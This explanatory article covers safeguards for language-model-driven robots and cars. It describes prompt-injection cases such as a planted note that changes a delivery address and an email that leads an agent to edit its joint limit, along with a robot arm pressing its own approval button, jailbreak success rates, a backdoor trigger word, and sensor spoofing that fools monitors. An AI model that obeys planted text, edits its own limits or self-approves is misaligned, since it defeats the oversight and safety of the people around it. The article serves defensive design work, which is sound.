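Other makers describe a wider separation between the cabin assistant and the driving controls. Tesla says on its website that its Grok assistant "does not issue commands to your vehicle". Digital Citizen's *What Is Grok in Tesla and How Does It Work* reports that Grok cannot open windows or change the climate settings, but can set a destination and adjust a route. Tesla may not count navigation as a vehicle command, or its statement may predate the feature.

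The distinction matters more when a car drives itself. A human driver can notice a wrong destination and ignore it, but a car that follows the route automatically will go there. Blocking an assistant's access to the brakes therefore doesn't prevent it from redirecting the car.

Assistants are also gaining access to more of the car. The Next Web's *GM is building its own in-vehicle AI assistant* reports that GM's assistant will use vehicle data that Google's Gemini cannot reach, for tasks such as predicting maintenance. Access to data doesn't let an assistant move a car, but each command a maker adds is another that planted text could trigger. These accounts describe what the makers intend, not how well the separation would hold if someone took control of the assistant.

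Permissions also need to cover the files that store a machine's limits, such as the joint limit that an email led Sun and Zhang's agent to change. An agent that can edit its limits isn't really bound by them. A safer design would let the planner read the settings but not change them, and keep a second copy of the most important limits in the motor controller.

### Asking a person first

The robot could ask the pharmacist to approve each trip, much as Gemini now asks users to approve device control. This works only if the pharmacist reads the request. Suppose the robot makes 40 deliveries a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. The pharmacist would get a malicious request about once every 250 days, after approving thousands of correct ones. If by then the pharmacist carefully reads only one request in five, the malicious one has an 80% chance of approval.

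These numbers are invented, but CISA similarly warns that frequent alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. The robot's questions would get more attention if it asked only about exceptions, such as an address that differs from the one on the order.

*AuthGuard-R* proposes matching the number of approvals to the risk. One operator could authorise a trip along a public corridor, but entering a restricted area might also need a supervisor's approval. Each approval applies to one action in one version of the mission, so permission to enter one room does not cover any other room.

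If the misled language model writes the approval request, the text may describe a routine delivery and leave out the new address. Ordinary software should therefore fill in the actual destination and the source of that address. The machine must also be unable to press the approval button itself. In Sun and Zhang's test with malicious software, the robot arm pressed it.

Joints move too fast for a person to approve every movement, so the checks have to be automatic. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it.

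### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks each planned action and blocks those that break set rules. It works in a loop:

1. The planner sends a proposed action to the monitor instead of the motors.
2. The monitor converts the action into a standard form, such as the type of movement, the target and the speed.
3. It reads the machine's current state and surroundings from sensors.
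4. It predicts what would happen if the machine carried out the action.
5. It compares the prediction with its rules.
6. It passes the action to the motors, slows it down, or replaces it with a safe response.

The loop then starts again, because a person may have moved in the meantime. Every command to the motors has to pass through the monitor. If the robot carries out the unchecked plan when the monitor crashes, an attacker can bypass the monitor by crashing it.

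Suppose the delivery robot has an arm for handing over parcels, and the altered plan tells it to swing the arm at 1 metre per second while a customer stands half a metre away. The monitor could calculate the gap it needs as:

gap = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a* + *w*(*t* + *v* ÷ *a*)

Here *v* is the arm's speed, *t* is the monitor's reaction time, *a* is how hard the arm can brake and *w* is how fast the customer might step towards it. The first two terms give the distance the arm travels before it stops, and the last gives the distance the customer could cover in that time. With a reaction time of 0.05 seconds, braking of 5 metres per second squared and a customer moving at up to 1.6 metres per second, the arm needs 0.55 metres of clearance. The customer is 0.5 metres away, so the monitor blocks the swing. At a quarter of the speed, the arm needs 0.18 metres, so the monitor could allow a slow handover.

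The monitor never has to know about the planted note. It would block the same swing if the planner had simply made a mistake.

Blocking an action may not be enough to make a machine safe if it is already moving. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple one that can do little except brake or hold still serves as a backup. Engineers can prove how the simple controller behaves, which is rarely possible for a large AI model. A monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe.

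If the delivery robot approaches a kerb at 1.5 metres per second, brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared and takes 0.1 seconds to react, it needs 0.9 metres to stop. The simple controller must take over before the robot gets any closer than that, even if the planner is about to turn the robot away. The monitor can return control to the planner once the robot is clear of the kerb, or wait for an operator.

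The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. On ice that halves the braking, the robot needs 1.65 metres to stop, so a switch at 0.9 metres comes too late. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, identify model accuracy as one of the main issues in giving real robots such guarantees. The simple response must also suit the machine, since braking does not help a fixed-wing drone.

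### Safe movements that nobody authorised

The monitor has stopped the arm, but the planted note also changed the destination from 12 Mill Lane to number 40. The robot breaks no safety rule when it drives there at walking pace along an empty pavement, avoids every obstacle and puts the medicines down gently.

*AuthGuard-R* deals with this by checking separately whether an action is safe and whether someone with authority approved it. The robot acts only if both checks pass.

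| Proposed action | Is it safe? | Was it authorised? | Safety monitor alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing the arm fast near the customer | No | Yes | Blocks it | Block it |
| Hand over the parcel slowly at number 12 | Yes | Yes | Allows it | Allow it |
| Drive to number 40 and leave the parcel | Yes | No | Allows it | Block it |

Besides the destination and other limits, the signed mission specifies one robot, so nobody can give it to a stronger robot. It also includes an expiry time and a single-use number, so nobody can reuse an old mission. Software converts the planner's output into a fixed set of fields and rejects any action with a missing or ambiguous field rather than guessing what the planner meant. A small separate policy can allow emergency actions such as stopping or calling for help.

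The researchers first tested the design on 11 unauthorised actions built to pass the safety rules, along with seven legitimate ones. All 11 got through both with no defence and with only the safety check. With both checks, the system blocked all 11 and still accepted the seven legitimate actions. Because the researchers chose physically safe actions, the result shows that a safety check alone can miss unauthorised actions, but it doesn't measure how often real attacks would get through this way.

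In the later trials, which used language models as planners, Qwen2.5 7B produced an unauthorised action in 86 of 120 trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 23 of 120. In one set of tests, Claude went along with all ten attempts to swap the object it was meant to handle, but with none of the ten attempts to change its goal. The authorisation check rejected every unauthorised action from both models. A developer could therefore replace the planner without having to trust the new one to resist planted text, though the trials tested only two small models and did not involve a moving robot.

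The check can enforce only the conditions written into the mission. In an early run, it wrongly let a robot return to base because the mission didn't require the battery to be low. After the researchers added that condition, the check rejected the same action. Writing complete missions may be the hardest part of using such a system outside a laboratory, where operators would have to foresee other conditions as well.

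### Can a monitor recognise danger from context?

A distance rule is easy to write, but many dangers depend on the situation. A hammer may be a tool or a weapon, and a doorway may be an emergency exit. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system from the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University. RoboGuard uses a second language model to apply general rules, such as not harming anyone, to the robot's current surroundings. It keeps the user's prompts from this model so that a malicious user cannot manipulate it.

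The second model receives a map of places and objects and writes precise rules in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always, eventually or never happen. For example, if a person is standing in an area, the rule might be that the robot never goes there. Ordinary software then checks the plan against the rules. If the plan breaks one, the software replaces it with a plan that obeys them all. A mathematical proof covers this step, but it doesn't guarantee that the language model wrote the right rules.

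The researchers tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or hitting a person, in simulated indoor and outdoor spaces.

| How the attacker asked for harm | Attack success rate without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| With a ready-made jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| With an automated jailbreak | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| With an automated jailbreak that could inspect RoboGuard and its map | Not tested | 5.2% |

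The robot still completed all the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, the automated jailbreak succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it. If those trials were a random sample, the jailbreak's true success rate with RoboGuard could be as high as about 8%.

These results are strong against malicious users, but Ravichandran and colleagues did not test tampered feeds. Their best-informed attacker could read the map but not alter it. They acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would cause safety failures, and Liu, Wang and colleagues have shown how much a few false entries in such a description can change a robot's plan.

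Researchers at Binghamton University built a plan checker called PROTEA for a different threat, which requires the attacker to tamper with the language model itself rather than with anything the robot later reads. They had hidden a trigger word in a language model, so that a robot whose instructions contained the word moved to "cut" a replica hand instead of a plastic apple. *AI Robots Fall Prey to Trigger Words* (gHale, 2026) explains that this could affect robotics companies that use models trained by someone else.

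*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a trusted language model to judge the robot's plan one action at a time. The model keeps a record of how each action changes the relevant objects. If the robot puts medicine in a cardboard box and later takes the box to the bin, the record shows that the medicine is still inside, even though throwing away the box would look harmless on its own.

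The researchers tested PROTEA on household plans, some with added harmful steps. They compared it with a simpler method in which the judge assessed the whole plan at once. In the table, precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged.

| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
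|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

Checking each step made these three judges overcautious, and they flagged actions such as walking towards a bin or throwing away clean towels. It helped three other judges, including Phi-4, which had caught only 50.7% of harmful plans when it assessed them whole. Precision would be much lower in a real home, where harmful plans are rarer than in these tests. All six judges are now old, so newer ones may do better.

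PROTEA could also catch some plans altered by planted text, since it judges the plan regardless of what caused it. But it assumes that the robot's description of the room is accurate, and the published algorithm doesn't give the judge the owner's request, so the judge can't recognise a wrong delivery address. Of the harms tested, the judges found the loss of important items hardest to detect, and that is the one closest to a misdelivered medicine.

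### Fixed limits on speed, force and area

A fixed speed limit applies to every plan, good or bad. Slowing a 40-kilogram robot from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second cuts its energy in a collision, ½*mv*², from 45 joules to 5. However, a 600-metre delivery then takes 20 minutes instead of less than seven.

False outside data cannot easily get around limits on speed and force, because the machine can measure both internally. Wheel or joint sensors measure speed, and motor current gives an estimate of force. A limit on area is weaker if it relies on satellite positioning, because a spoofed position can make a robot that has left its permitted zone appear to be inside it. A locked gate still works when the robot's calculated position is wrong.

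Limits on speed and force don't stop a robot from blocking an exit or leaving medicines at the wrong door. An area limit prevents the wrong delivery only if that door is outside the permitted zone, and two doors on the same street, such as numbers 12 and 40, may both be inside it.

### What official guidance and rules cover

CISA and its partners say that language models in industrial control "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They advise operators to keep a person involved when AI actively controls equipment, and to set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses, because people who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it.

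The guidance is voluntary and written for critical infrastructure. It extends to building management systems, but it fits delivery robots poorly. If a robot's maker followed it anyway, a language model could suggest a route but not decide whether a road was safe to cross. The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment.

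Binding rules cover some outside data. UN Regulation No. 155 on vehicle cybersecurity lists spoofed messages, including satellite navigation messages, among the threats that manufacturers must consider. The countermeasure it lists for them is to verify that messages are authentic and unaltered, which suits radio messages better than road signs.

The EU's Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could lead to a hazardous situation. This wording is broad enough to cover a false sensor signal that makes a robot arm hit someone. It probably doesn't cover an attack that makes a robot leave a parcel at the wrong door, because that isn't normally hazardous. A safety monitor that doesn't check authorisation has much the same gap.

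### When the monitor is deceived too

A monitor that uses the same sensors as the planner can make the same errors. If a false lidar signal hides the customer, the planner finds a clear path and the monitor calculates a safe gap. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of dangerous movements when its sensor data are correct, but all of them when an attack has falsified the data. If one attack in five falsifies the data, the monitor misses 20.8% of dangerous movements (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01), about 20 times the rate in an ordinary test.

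Authorisation checks have the same weakness. *AuthGuard-R* gives the example of a robot that is in Room 103 while its positioning software reports Room 101. The signed mission permits a delivery in Room 101, so the check approves the delivery even though the robot is in the wrong room.

A pressure-sensitive bumper is harder to spoof because it doesn't rely on images, maps or satellite signals. But it reacts only on contact, so it protects people only if the robot is already moving slowly.

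The monitor needs live information to recognize danger, so designers can't solve the problem by withholding all outside data. In one of RoboGuard's real-world tests, the robot's map contained no people at first, so the monitor allowed the robot to explore. When the robot's sensors detected a person, RoboGuard used that information to write a new rule and blocked the collision.
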